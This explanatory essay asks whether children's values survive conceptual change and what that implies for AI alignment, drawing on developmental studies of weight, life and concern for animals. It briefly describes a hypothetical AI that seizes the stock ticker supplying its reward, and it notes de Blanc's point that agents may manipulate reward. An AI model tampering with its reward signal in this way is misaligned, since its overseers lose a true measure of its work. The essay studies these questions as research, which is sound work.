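# Whether children's values survive changes in their concepts, and what that shows about AI

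## Concepts, values and the claim about children

Conceptual change happens when a person comes to understand part of the world in a new way, so that old categories merge, split or drop out. Developmental psychologists study it in children, who between infancy and adolescence rework their ideas of what is alive, what a mind is, what numbers are and what makes an act wrong. Throughout these changes, children go on caring about things such as a parent, a pet or a fair share of the cake. Some people who work on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend, see this as an encouraging precedent. If children's values survive changes in their concepts, perhaps a trained AI system's values could too. The problem of preserving values through such changes was first named in work on artificial agents.

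### Goals that lose their terms

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that chooses its actions using a model of its surroundings. De Blanc calls this model an ontology, which here means the kinds of things a mind takes to exist and uses to describe the world. The agent's goal is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every state the model can describe. If the agent finds a better model, the old rule may no longer apply to anything, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move. In a quantum model atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may not mention them at all, so the agent can no longer work out how good a given state is.

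A thought experiment that alignment writers discussed in 2012 describes the same failure in a household robot. The robot's job is to find and collect its owner's spare change. Its model of the world contains everyday objects, high-school physics and a little psychology for people and pets. A prankster replaces this model with one based on modern particle physics. The robot's utility function is written to take a list of objects with shapes and colours, so the new model causes an error and the robot crashes. The coins are still under the sofa, but the new model, though more accurate, has no item that represents a coin.

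De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old ontology, O₀, to the new one, O₁. Let U be the utility function on the states of O₀, and suppose a map φ takes each state of O₁ to a state of O₀, or to a probability distribution over several. The agent can then evaluate a new state by applying U to the corresponding old state, so its new goal is U∘φ. The difficulty lies in choosing φ, and de Blanc does this by comparing the two models' predictions. With φ and a companion map going the other way, one can translate a state of the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict what an action will do, and translate the prediction back. The result should match the new model's direct prediction as closely as possible. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should also agree, through the maps, about what the agent's sensors will report. A search program adjusts both maps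 to reduce the total mismatch.

De Blanc tested the method on a small case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four places. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best of ten runs of the search matched the ends to the ends, and split the new middle place almost evenly between the old second and third places. The translated goal gives the right end a value of 1 and every other place 0, which agrees with common sense. But this goal depends on a landmark that both models share. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second of the four places, the same map would give full value to the new second place and about half value to the new middle, and the old goal does not settle whether that is right. De Blanc calls the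 method ad hoc and says that it would not be computationally tractable for large ontologies.

One way to avoid this problem is to have the agent maximise reward, a number that arrives through one of its inputs, instead of giving it a goal about the world. The inputs stay the same when the agent's model changes, so a goal about them never loses its terms. AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works this way. De Blanc dislikes this approach for machines, because whoever builds an agent cares about what happens in the world, and reward is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. He adds that people and other animals do rely on something like reward, though only in part. If part of a child's caring depends on bodily signals that new concepts don't change, it is not surprising that the caring lasts, but a machine without such signals could not be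 relied on to keep its values in the same way. De Blanc ends by asking for research on how human beings reinterpret their values in new ontologies.

### Adding to concepts and rebuilding them

Psychologists had by then spent decades studying the half of that question about concepts. Most of what children learn doesn't change their concepts. A girl who knows about dogs and hears of poodles and collies learns more about dogs, but her concept of a dog stays the same. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey and her colleagues call this enrichment and distinguish it from changes after which a child's earlier concepts can no longer express what the child thinks.

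Johnson and Carey (1998), in *Knowledge Enrichment and Conceptual Change in Folkbiology*, describe several forms of conceptual change, with examples from the history of science. One concept can split into two, as when Galileo separated average from instantaneous velocity. Unlike in the case of the poodles, the undivided parent concept then drops out of use. Things that seemed fundamentally different can come to fall under one concept. A property can turn out to be a relation, as weight did for Newton. Or the core features that make a thing what it is can change. Johnson and Carey also limit the claim. They see no sharp line between enrichment and conceptual change, they expect the change to take years, and they reject the view that the theories before and after it are radically incommensurable.

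Weight is a good example. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, gave 78 children between three and nine a long series of tasks with blocks and cylinders. They first checked whether children confuse weight with size, as Jean Piaget, the Swiss founder of this field, had sometimes suggested. A child held a cube and predicted whether it would fit into a box or collapse a foam-rubber bridge. Even the three-year-olds distinguished size from weight. Their mistakes about weight mostly involved objects that felt almost equally heavy.

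To test children's grasp of density, the experimenters used pairs of equal-sized pieces to teach each child that steel is heavier than aluminium. They then asked the child to sort ten pieces of different sizes, all covered in contact paper, into a steel family and an aluminium family. Some of the aluminium pieces were large enough to outweigh the small steel ones, so a child who went by heaviness alone would put those in the wrong family. Among the three-year-olds, 61 per cent sorted by heaviness alone, as did 61 per cent of the four-year-olds. Half of the five-year-olds and 58 per cent of the six- and seven-year-olds mixed two standards, judging some pieces by how heavy they felt and others by how heavy they were for their size. Half of the eight- and nine-year-olds sorted by density. In another task, the children held two uncovered cylinders and decided whether one was made of "a heavier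 kind of stuff", and three-quarters of the oldest group got everything right.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the children in the middle have a single concept that they use for both weight and density. This is plausible because "heavy" always implies a comparison (a heavy telephone is not a heavy object), and a child may switch from one standard of comparison to another without noticing that there are two. The concept counts as single because the child never applies its two components separately and systematically, sometimes applies both to the same problem, and has no beliefs about how they relate. The seventeenth-century experimenters of the Florentine Academy, who worked with the first thermometers, likewise had a single concept where Joseph Black, a century later, had two, heat and temperature.

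Other changes accompany the split. The older children also think that an object consists of its material all the way through, and that weight is a basic property of matter. The younger ones do not, and *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011) reports that they are confident a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. The study is limited. It compared children of different ages, only a dozen in each of the two oldest groups and most of them from one private day school in Massachusetts, and it did not follow any child through the change.

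Such a change might leave it unclear what a value applies to. Suppose a six-year-old loves heavy things, and by nine she has learned to distinguish weight from density. She can now tell that a small steel ball is denser than a large wooden one, but that the wooden one weighs more. Her old liking for heavy things doesn't determine which she will prefer. She will probably go on liking one or the other, and may well say that she always did.

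### Whether rebuilding happens at all

Many psychologists doubt that children rebuild their concepts. On the view that Johnson and Carey call accretionist, the basic kinds are in place by the preschool years and the child only adds to them. They name Frank Keil among its defenders for biology, Elizabeth Spelke for intuitive physics, and Alan Leslie for theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict what people do by their beliefs and desires. A more general objection comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. On the usual picture, people learn a concept by forming a hypothesis about it and testing the hypothesis against experience. But nobody can form a hypothesis in terms they do not possess, so learning could not produce a truly new concept. Whatever looked new would have been there all along or would be a combination of concepts that were.

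Carey takes the difficulty seriously, since she too thinks of learning as hypothesis testing in a broad sense. Her solution is a process she calls bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The child first learns a set of symbols and how they relate to one another, and learns most of their meaning later. Middle-class American children, for instance, can recite the number words soon after their second birthday but take another year and a half to two years to understand how counting represents number. Carey's other evidence is that the new systems are hard to learn. A large proportion of secondary-school students never fully acquire the adult theory of matter, although their schools teach it. Carey (2000) argues in *Science Education as Conceptual Change* that the framework students already have is more of an obstacle than what they lack.

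Those who believe in restructuring disagree with one another. Piaget thought infants begin with only sensation and movement, while Carey thinks they begin with concepts of objects, agents and number. Smith, Carey and colleagues think young children's concepts are of the same kind as adults', which Piaget denied. Gopnik (2011), in *A unified account of abstract structure and conceptual change*, sees no need for Carey's radical break between innate structure and later learning, because both follow the same principles in her own preferred probabilistic models. Margolis and Laurence (2011) agree with Carey that people can learn new basic concepts, but think bootstrapping is only one way to do so. In her reply to critics, *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, Carey (2011) notes that some of them deny discontinuity altogether while others find it much more common than she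 does. The camps also overlap. Carey and Spelke (1996) wrote together on how children resemble scientists, and cautioned that much of what children know does not come from theories.

At least one experiment has tried to test enrichment against restructuring. Johnson and Carey reasoned that if enrichment is the whole story, a person who knows a great many facts about animals should also have the biological concepts that normally accompany such knowledge. They tested ten people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that causes intellectual disability together with a large vocabulary and a liking for talk. On general knowledge of animals, such as naming them and judging which things have which bodily properties, the ten did as well as a comparison group with a mental age of nearly eleven. On questions about life, death and what makes an animal the species it is, they performed like six-year-olds.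 One young woman with the syndrome, who was fond of vampire novels, could describe what vampires do at night but had never wondered why, and after long thought decided that they "must have an inordinate fondness for necks". The two sets of questions made equal demands as tasks, so a difference in task difficulty doesn't explain the gap. Results from ten people with an unusual condition can show that accumulating facts and restructuring concepts are separable, but not that every child restructures.

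If the accretionists are right about biology, a child's fondness for animals is attached to the same concept at four and at ten, so its survival needs no explanation. The claim that children's values survive changes in their concepts is interesting only where something like Carey's account is true.

### The warning from object permanence

Object permanence, the understanding that things go on existing when nobody can see them, was once the standard example of a deep change in a child's picture of the world. Piaget held that babies lack it for most of their first year. His evidence was that they do not search for hidden objects. Scientific American's *Reaching in the Dark* describes the test, in which a toy is hidden under a blanket and babies under about seven months do not reach for it. Somewhat older infants do reach, but after finding the toy several times in one spot, they mistakenly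 look there again even after watching someone hide it elsewhere.

Later experimenters measured how long babies looked at a scene instead of asking them to reach. In one kind of test, an object travels behind a screen with a large window in it but fails to appear in the window, which would be possible only if it briefly ceased to exist. Infants look longer at such scenes than at ordinary ones, and by this measure, at two and a half months they seem to expect hidden objects to persist. Their failure to find a hidden toy can then be explained by the demands of the search. Reaching for something unseen takes planning and memory, and searching in the right place takes the ability to hold back a practised movement. Carey attributes infants' repeated searches at the old spot at least in part to immature control of this sort.

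Carey and Spelke regard the capacity to represent objects as innate, and Carey points out that newborn chicks have it too. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, object that Spelke assumes innateness and leaves out how the knowledge develops. Babies may be born with this capacity or may acquire it within weeks. Either way, the evidence no longer supports a dramatic shift at about eight months, at least in what babies take to exist.

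Anyone who claims that a child's value survived a change in one of her concepts needs evidence both that the value persisted and that the concept changed. People forget the evidence of conceptual change, which has to come from tasks easy enough for a younger child to pass if she already had the new concept.

### What children are supposed to show

The other piece is the value, which here means a lasting tendency to care about something, shown in feeling, choice or judgment. De Blanc's agents have one number for each state of the world, and everything they do follows from those numbers. Children have no such numbers, and their judgments, choices and feelings need not agree at any one age or change together. A boy can insist that everybody should get the same number of sweets and then keep most of them, or cry over a dead hamster without thinking that anyone did wrong. This makes it hard to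 compare children of different ages, because a researcher can watch what a toddler does but will often ask a twelve-year-old what she thinks. If the toddler comforts a crying friend and the twelve-year-old says that kindness matters, the same value may have lasted ten years, or the researcher may have measured two different things.

The claim is that values can survive a change of ontology, because children go through one deep change of concepts after another, without anyone rewriting their goals, and still care about the people, animals and things they cared about before. On this view, a learning system needs no special translation procedure of de Blanc's kind. An early version appeared in 2012, in a comment on the story of the spare-change robot. The commenter imagined a baby acquiring the sense that objects persist, and found it implausible that the baby's utility function changes along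 the way. The commenter argued that the brain's reward circuitry evaluates predicted states of the world both before and after the shift. Predictions with lasting objects are very different from predictions without them, but both belong to a broader class of inputs that this circuitry can take. The commenter added that psychologists might no longer believe in the shift.

They mostly do not, so the original example is weak, but the same reasoning could use other changes in childhood. Alignment writers, including Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, have since used human learning as an existence proof, an argument that something is possible because at least one case of it exists. What the human case shows to be possible depends on how the value came through the change. A child who still cares about animals after learning what life is might have kept the value, learned it again from adults, rebuilt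 it from an innate drive, or merely given the old name to whatever was left. The commenter's version assumes that the circuitry stays fixed, so it already leans towards the innate drive.

The machines in the comparison are mostly large language models. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, and each error adjusts the numerical weights that determine its behaviour. Most of what the model can describe, and so most of its ontology, comes from this stage. Post-training then shapes the model's conduct. Developers train it on examples of good answers, and they also score its own answers and adjust the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. They call this score a reward. De Blanc uses the word slightly differently, for the thing an agent tries to maximise. In post-training, reward is the quantity developers use to change the model,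 which leaves open what the model itself comes to favour.

De Blanc's method starts with a programmer who designed the first ontology and can read it, and he warned that an ontology learned from experience might not be readable in that way. Nobody writes down a utility function at any stage of a language model's training. Its concepts and leanings both come from training, and the concepts can keep changing while the leanings form. In that respect, it is closer to a child than to the robot with the coins.

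## How to tell a value that persisted from one learned again

A four-year-old girl loves the family dog, which she thinks of as a kind of person who barks. By ten she knows that it is an animal with a heart and lungs, that it understands little of what she tells it, and that it will probably die before she grows up. She still loves it, and this could have happened in at least four ways.

Her love may show persistence, meaning that it stayed with the dog while she learned what dogs are, without anyone teaching it to her again. In relearning, the old feeling fades along with the old idea of the dog, and her parents teach her to care for new reasons, perhaps by explaining that animals can suffer. In re-derivation, the dog's warmth and round eyes set off an innate urge to look after small creatures. This urge never changed, and it produces a new attachment under the new concept just as it produced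 the old one. In retrospective labelling, people call whatever is left after the change the original value. She may have loved having something soft to hold at four and love the dog's company at ten, and sincerely say that she has always loved the dog.

Seeing her with the dog at four and again at ten doesn't settle which of these happened. Four other observations would help.

| | Gap or dip while the concept changes | Fresh teaching | Cases nobody taught | Same individuals before and after |
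|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | None, apart from some confusion over the new concept | Unnecessary | The child extends the value to them unprompted, much as her old value would lead one to expect | Yes, with few exceptions |
| Relearning | A gap until adults teach the value again | Necessary | The child extends the value patchily, depending on the lessons | Only if the same children get the teaching both times |
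| Re-derivation | Perhaps a short gap, which closes without help | Unnecessary | The child extends the value to whatever sets off the drive | Mostly those with a strong drive, plus some newcomers |
| Retrospective labelling | Possibly a change that the child doesn't remember | No prediction | No prediction, since any result can take the old name | Some who say they always held the value did not |

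Suppose the girl meets a neighbour's tame snake, and nobody has ever told her how to treat snakes. If her original value persisted, and part of what she cared about in the dog was that it could be hurt, she would be gentle with the snake now that she knows snakes can be hurt too. If her parents retaught her kindness with examples of dogs and cats, she may be kind to hamsters but indifferent to the snake. If the value came back through a drive that responds to fur and round eyes, she may feel nothing for the snake however much biology she knows. Labelling is compatible with all of these reactions, and afterwards she would say she had always felt this way about animals.

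Persistence and re-derivation are the hardest to tell apart because neither requires a teacher. They lead to different behaviour only where the drive and the old value favour different things, as with the snake, or in a child who lacks the drive. Relearning can also look like persistence. If adults never stop telling a child to be kind, the new lessons may arrive before the old value lapses, leaving no visible gap. A dip doesn't prove that a value was lost, either. A girl who is working out what "alive" means may give muddled answers about her dog while her feelings for it are unchanged, just as babies can fail to find a hidden toy that they know is there.

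### Whether people only rename what is left

Retrospective labelling is a claim about how people describe their values, so it can be true together with any of the others. Part of the girl's old feeling may persist while she mistakes that part for the whole. The idea came up in 2022, in the comments on a post by Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who argued that alignment researchers should study how people acquire their values over a lifetime. A critic objected that human values aren't especially stable. The critic was apparently Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher whose vocabulary the comments use. He argued that people have limited abilities and that, within those limits, they call whatever stays the same in them their values. If they could modify themselves and raise their intelligence at will, different parts would stay the same.

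Turner replied by imagining that he had pills that could change his values in any way, and that he understood what each would do. He asked whether he would really choose one that left him with values almost completely at odds with his present ones. Armstrong thought this was the wrong angle, though he admitted he had introduced it, and offered another case. An AI system runs a company, and its reward is the stock price shown on a ticker. While it is weak, it can raise the number only by making the company more valuable. Once it is powerful enough, it takes over the ticker. In Armstrong's view, its reward function never changed, and seizing the ticker is a perfectly correct extension of that function to a world where the number no longer tracks the company's value.

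Armstrong saw a similar case in contraception. People's earlier values seem to have bundled having children with enjoying sex, and contraception let them keep the enjoyment without the children. Most people today regard this as a fair continuation of the old values, but some strongly disagree, and a survey taken beforehand would have produced mixed answers. So people like to think they kept their true values through such changes, when they may have given that name afterwards to whatever they kept. Armstrong agreed that people keep something of their earlier values and adjust the rest, and that they have some skill at it.

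Turner did not accept the comparison. He thought that the two desires came from different kinds of past reinforcement and that nothing like the seizure of the ticker had happened. He believed that some mechanism makes people good at handling changes of ontology, and that researchers should find out how it works instead of copying what it produces. Armstrong suspected that the procedure people use might be more valuable than whatever produced it. He suggested that people grasp numbers below five by instinct, but that the method of addition they invented works for any number. Turner answered that he meant the principles by which the procedure works, which can be found by studying how people learn, and he doubted that even the sense of small numbers is innate. By the end, the two nearly agreed that they differed partly in emphasis.

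The exchange leaves the four possibilities open. Turner could be right that there is a mechanism, and that mechanism might preserve a value, rebuild it from a drive or make children quick to learn it again from adults. Armstrong argues that judging whether people handle the changes well requires a standard, which we take from the values we have now. Contraception is an awkward example for him, though, because the comparison is between populations over a long period. Not everyone who welcomed it had once held the whole bundle, so it is little evidence of what happens to a value within one life.

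Armstrong uses "model splintering" for ontological crises and milder breaks of the same kind, and "concept extrapolation" for the work of extending old concepts across the break. In Filan's interview with him, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he places these breaks on a continuum, from whether a car in a new colour is still a car to a full change of ontology. Sometimes an old concept has one clear successor, as energy did after relativity, and sometimes it has several. The old idea of temperature, which was just whether the day felt hot or cold, led both to the physicist's quantity and to the study of how people sense warmth.

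He also describes a small artificial case. A system learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad", and it earns reward for the "happy" pictures. Then it becomes able to change the writing, so the word and the smile no longer go together. Its past rewards fit both equally well, so they don't determine which one it should now pursue. Armstrong's approach has the system generate several candidate goals once it notices that the two have separated.

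Children can face the same split, like the girl who loved heavy things before she could tell weight from density. When a four-year-old who has always shared sweets of one size first shares big and small ones, she has to choose between giving everybody the same number and giving everybody the same amount. To learn which of these her old value favoured, a researcher would have to record how she decides between them before her concept changes, which is possible only if she already understands cases where they differ. If she doesn't, there may be no fact about which value she had. Armstrong doubts that there is any true essence of human value to recover. He considers the move from "all men are created equal" to votes for women a successful extrapolation, although it contradicts what the men who wrote the sentence intended. But the people who judge it successful already hold the later value, so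 his objection about labelling applies here too.

### Equal averages

Most evidence about children begins with averages. Suppose researchers ask 100 four-year-olds to divide some sweets, and 70 divide them equally. When the same 100 children are eight, 70 again divide them equally. These may not be the same 70 children, so the result doesn't show that the value lasted in all of them. Only 30 children failed to share equally at four, so between 40 and 70 of those who shared equally at eight must also have done so at four. If sharing at four had no bearing on sharing at eight, we would expect 49 children (70 per cent of 70) to share equally at both ages, and the number would usually fall between 45 and 53.

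| Shared at both ages | Stopped sharing | Started sharing | Shared at neither age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 |
| 61 | 9 | 9 | 21 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

In every row of this table, 70 children share at each age. In the first row, children who shared at four are less likely to share at eight than those who didn't. In the second, 49 children appear to have kept a value, but sharing at four does not predict sharing at eight.

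Psychologists distinguish change in a group from change in its individual members, but they don't agree on the words. *Continuity and Stability in Development* (Bornstein, Putnick and Esposito, 2017) uses "continuity" when a group's average stays level and "stability" when individuals keep their places relative to one another. In these terms, vocabulary is stable but not continuous, because all children learn more words while the talkative ones tend to stay ahead. *Reexamining Developmental Continuity and Discontinuity in the 21st Century* (Petersen, 2024) uses "continuity" for the course of an individual and "stability" for characteristics of a group. So a paper that reports continuity in children's kindness may mean that the average stayed the same or that each child's kindness did.

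A child can also keep her place among other children without keeping a value. If every child becomes more selfish by the same amount, their order doesn't change. A different measure is whether a person ranks her own values in the same order over time. *Stick to your role!*, which adapts both measures to study language models, explains the difference with two questions: whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does, and whether Jack always values tradition more than benevolence. The second is closer to what people mean when they say that a child's values survived.

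Errors in the test have the opposite effect. Suppose 75 of the 100 children value equal shares, no child changes between the two ages, and the test gives the wrong result for one child in ten each time. The test will then record about 70 sharers at each age, but only 61 children will share on both occasions, as in the third row of the table. Eighteen children will appear to have gained or lost the value, though none did. This is one reason Petersen recommends testing children on at least three occasions, since two tests aren't enough to distinguish a real change from an error.

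Even a perfect overlap of 70 wouldn't rule out relearning. All 70 children might have stopped caring about equal shares at six, then learned to care again from the same parents who first taught them. Bornstein and colleagues call stability mediated when a third factor, such as the way a mother talks to her child, keeps a characteristic the same. In 1978, the psychologist Jerome Kagan and his colleagues found that attentive infants later had higher IQ scores before adolescence, which looked like a lasting trait of the child. The link disappeared once they accounted for the family's social and economic position.

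### The same disposition in different forms

Dividing sweets equally may not mean the same thing at four and at eight, though the example has so far assumed that it does. Kagan distinguished the form of a behaviour from the reason for it, and either can change while the other stays the same. An eight-month-old may cry because she is hungry, and an eight-year-old because she expects punishment. Kagan used the term phenotypic continuity for cases like this, where the form is the same but the reasons differ. A child who shares at four to please her mother, and at eight because she thinks it fair, would be another case. Counting her among the 70 at both ages would describe her conduct correctly but wrongly imply that she held the same value throughout.

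In heterotypic continuity, the same reason leads to different behavior at different ages. A child who pats a crying friend as a toddler and later tells a bully to stop may be acting on the same concern. Petersen reports Kagan's example from a study that followed people from childhood to adulthood. Girls who often had tantrums between six and ten tended to become women who were more motivated in school, less dependent and more masculine in their interests. Kagan and Howard Moss attributed both the tantrums and the adult traits to a reluctance to behave as people expected girls and women to.

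A researcher who gives the same test at every age may conclude that a value has disappeared when it has only changed form. Kagan thought such changes particularly likely in the first ten years of life, when children learn better ways of getting what they want and adults insist that they drop babyish ones. Children also rebuild many of their concepts in those years. Petersen, Demko and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Development of Psychopathology Using Changing Measures to Account for Heterotypic Continuity*, measured how much the choice of test matters. They assessed 231 children every nine months, up to four times each, and together the children covered ages three to seven and a half. Parents and teachers filled in questionnaires about aggression, disobedience and similar problems, and several observers rated how well each child complied with instructions during laboratory visits.

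The researchers then compared three ways of scoring parents' answers: keeping only the questions that suit every age, asking all the questions at all ages, or using the questions that suit each age. The third worked best. Its scores correlated with observers' ratings of compliance at −0.22, against −0.15 for the shared questions and −0.09 for all of them. Negative correlations are expected because children with more behaviour problems should comply less. When the researchers also used a statistical model to put the different questionnaires on one scale, the correlation was −0.25. All these correlations are weak. If the model's classification is right, the two usual methods also misclassified many children as having kept or outgrown their problems. The study concerned behaviour problems, not values, but anyone testing whether a value lasted has to make the same choice of questions.

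Changing the test with age creates a different danger, because a researcher can then treat almost any two behaviours as signs of one disposition. Psychiatrists often use the term "heterotypic continuity" more loosely than Kagan did. *Heterotypic and homotypic continuity in psychopathology*, a review of mental disorders over the lifespan, uses it to mean that one disorder predicts a different one later. Petersen points out that prediction is not enough to show continuity, and describes three ways an early behaviour can predict a later one without a common source.

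An early behaviour can be linked to a different later one even when the two don't express the same value. They may come from separate dispositions that develop side by side. Suckling and eating both get rats food, but they rely on unrelated mechanisms, and young rats do both for a time. The early behaviour may also cause the later one, as when drug use leads to depression. Similarly, a girl who comforts other children may make many friends, and having friends may teach her loyalty. Her loyalty would then be a consequence of her kindness, not the same value in another form. Finally, both behaviours may have a common outside cause, like the family circumstances in the infant study. Kagan complained in 1980 that his colleagues had been "so eager to find heterotypic continuities", in which one disposition shows itself in different behaviours over time, that they neglected continuing social influences.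 Petersen thinks researchers have demonstrated few cases convincingly, despite the attention the idea has received. Studies that follow helpful children into later life depend on heterotypic continuity whenever they measure helpfulness in a different way at each age.

### What each kind of study can separate

A cross-sectional study compares different children of different ages, so it observes each child only once. Petersen concludes that such a study cannot, by definition, establish either continuity or discontinuity. It can show that the average is similar at four and at eight. *Longitudinal analysis of the ABCD® study*, a guide to a large study of American adolescents, notes that comparing averages is a common first step even in studies that follow the same children. But averages can hide a gap that every child goes through. Suppose every child stops sharing for three months at some point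 between four and eight, each at a different time. On any given day only one child in sixteen is in the gap, so if 70 in 100 children would otherwise share, about 66 do. A study with thirty children in each age group would not detect that difference.

A cross-sectional study can also show that children with the newer concept care more, or less, than those without it, but that doesn't show that acquiring the concept changes how much a child cares. Patterns across people can differ widely from patterns of change within a person. *Beyond Structure and Change*, a study of intellectual development, includes data from three yearly rounds of testing. The average correlation between measures was 0.127 across different people and 0.027 for changes within the same people.

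Longitudinal studies, which test the same children repeatedly, can show which of the 70 held the value both before and after the change. How well they detect a gap depends on how often researchers test the children. *Arguments from Developmental Order*, a philosophical paper about cognitive development, observes that the apparent shape of a child's development varies with the interval between measurements. If each child's gap lasted three months, yearly tests would catch only about a quarter of the children during it. Because children usually keep the same parents and innate drives throughout, a longitudinal study alone can seldom distinguish persistence from relearning or re-derivation.

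In a training study, experimenters teach the new concept to a randomly chosen half of the children, say nothing about the value, and measure the value in both halves before and after. Because the assignment is random, parents and age can't explain a difference between the groups. If the trained children's value dips and returns only after someone teaches it again, relearning is the likely explanation. If it never dips, relearning is much less likely, but persistence and re-derivation remain possible. In practice, a few weeks of lessons may give children new answers without a new concept, those who learn quickly may have been about to change anyway, and a friendly adult who spends hours with a child may teach more than she intends.

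Natural experiments use differences that no researcher arranged, such as families that correct their children in different ways, or an injury to the parts of the brain that supply innate drives. Separating relearning from re-derivation, and re-derivation from persistence, would require withholding all moral teaching from a child or removing a drive, which no experimenter could decently do. Natural experiments can therefore, in principle, separate more than training studies can. But families that correct their children differently also differ in other ways, and a brain injury rarely affects only one thing, so a careful training study is often more trustworthy on the questions it can reach.

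To rule out retrospective labelling, a researcher needs a record made before the change, and a ten-year-old's memory of what she cared about at four is not enough. Longitudinal and training studies have such records, but many natural experiments do not.

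## Age comparisons of the concept of life and concern for animals and plants

Children and adults disagree about which things are alive. Piaget asked children whether things like the sun or a bicycle were alive, and why. The youngest said yes to anything that does something. Somewhat older children looked for movement, and later for movement that a thing starts by itself, which ruled out the bicycle but not the sun or the wind. Most did not limit life to animals and plants, or to animals alone, until about eleven. Piaget called the early answers animism. The word "alive" may partly explain them, since children also hear that batteries die, and a four-year-old who says the sun is alive doesn't necessarily expect it to get hungry. *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction*, a paper on why people treat other things as persons, notes that babies already distinguish animate from inanimate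 objects in their first year.

Carey argued in the 1980s that the deeper change is in how children explain what living things do. A four-year-old explains eating by what people want, saying that they are hungry or that it is dinner time. By about ten, a child explains eating by what the body needs, and groups animals and plants, which once seemed very different, together as living things.

Much of the evidence came from a task described in *Humans (really) are animals*. An experimenter tells a child that people, or dogs, have an unfamiliar bodily property, such as having an omentum, and asks which other things might have it. City four-year-olds who heard about people extended the property to many animals, but those who heard about dogs did not. Older children and adults extended it widely in both cases. Young children seemed to understand animals by comparing them with people, and for decades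 psychologists took the difference between age groups as a sign of conceptual change.

The Japanese psychologists Kayoko Inagaki and Giyoo Hatano thought that children have a simple biology by about the age of six, earlier than Carey had proposed. On their account, children think that food and water supply a vital force that keeps the body active and makes it grow. This "vitalist" biology explains eating by what food does for the body instead of by what the eater wants, though it doesn't include cells or digestion. It also gives children a reason to group plants with animals, because plants take in water and grow.

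Children's ideas of death change over roughly the same years. Preschool children often think of death as like sleep or a journey, so they might expect a dead hamster to come back, or think it might be hungry where it is now. Later they understand that death is permanent, that every living thing dies, and that a dead body does not feel or do anything. Vitalist biology makes this easier to grasp, since it holds that a body stops working when it loses its vital force.

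These changes could weaken a child's concern for animals or widen it. A child might care less about dogs after learning how little they resemble people, or start to care about worms and grass after learning that they are alive.

### Where children start

Contrary to the usual account, children may not all begin by understanding animals through people. Patricia Herrmann, Sandra Waxman and Douglas Medin gave a version of the omentum task to younger city children. Five-year-olds showed the human-centred pattern, but three-year-olds did not. These children therefore seem to pick up the human-centred view between the ages of three and five.

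Children probably learn from their surroundings to treat animals as persons. *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* argues that they learn this mainly in societies where people have little contact with animals, from adults who talk and play as if animals were persons. *Humans (really) are animals* also reports that picture books influence how five-year-old city children see the relation between people and other animals.

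The change after five may also be less complete than the story suggests. *Attitudes of Young Adults toward Animals*, a study of secondary-school students in Belgium and the Netherlands, cites earlier research in which most children rejected the idea that humans are animals. A child can accept that people and dogs share an organ without putting them in the same category for every purpose.

A girl who loves her dog at three and still loves it at ten may have gone through two changes in between, first towards a human-centred view of animals and then away from it. A girl who grew up on a farm may have gone through neither, in which case her fondness for the animals there would not show that values survive such changes.

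### The old concept in adults

A new concept may also fail to replace the old one. When Robert Goldberg and Sharon Thompson-Schill asked university students to decide quickly whether things were alive, the students were slower and less accurate with plants than with animals, and had more trouble with non-living things that move than with those that don't. Biology professors did better with plants than the students did, but they too found plants harder than animals. Similarly, Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel found that, across ten areas of science and mathematics, educated adults were slower and less accurate at judging statements on which a childish theory and the scientific one disagree than statements on which the two agree.

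These results suggest that the old concept still influences adults after they learn the new one, and that they have to override it. Slowness with plants alone would be weak evidence, because people might think about plants less often, but that would not explain their trouble with moving objects. Adults can also hold two ideas of death at once, even without time pressure. Many know what happens to a dead body and still speak of a dead grandmother as watching over them.

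If a child keeps the old concept alongside the new one, her value might never have had to transfer. When the girl greets her dog at the door, she could still love it as a person who barks, and think of it as an animal with a heart and lungs in biology lessons and at the vet. Her love would have lasted without going through an ontological crisis. This also would not be conceptual change in Johnson and Carey's full sense, because she would still be using the old concept.

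The experiments on speed measured how people classify things, not what they care about, so the idea remains a conjecture about values. Researchers could test it by checking whether adults' concern for animals looks more like a child's when they have to answer fast. The studies of concern described below did not put participants under time pressure.

### Saving people or saving animals

Wilks and Caviola (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, told 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 American adults about two sinking boats. One boat held people and the other held dogs or pigs, in numbers from one to a hundred. Nobody on board could swim. Participants could save one boat or say that they couldn't decide.

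When children had to choose between saving a boat with one person and a boat with one dog, 35 per cent saved the person, 28 per cent saved the dog and the rest could not decide. Among adults, 85 per cent saved the person. With a hundred dogs, 71 per cent of the children saved the dogs, while 61 per cent of the adults still saved the one person. Wilks and Caviola write in their summary that almost all adults did so, which overstates the result for dogs. Children valued pigs less than dogs, but most would still save ten pigs over one person.

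The researchers combined each participant's answers into a score, giving more weight to choices that involved larger numbers. Scores could range from about −15, for someone who always favoured animals, to about 15, for someone who always favoured people. The children averaged 0.2 when the animals were dogs and 4.6 when they were pigs. The adults averaged 9.9 for dogs and 12.3 for pigs.

To check whether children were just choosing the boat with more in it, the experimenters also asked about one person and ten plates. Leaving out the children who saved the plates made no difference to the pattern. A second study checked whether children were reporting which animals they like rather than what they think is right. In it, 61 children and 64 adults said which boat Mr X, who always does the right thing, would save. The children's scores rose slightly, to 1.7 for dogs and 5.2 for pigs, but stayed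 far below the adults'.

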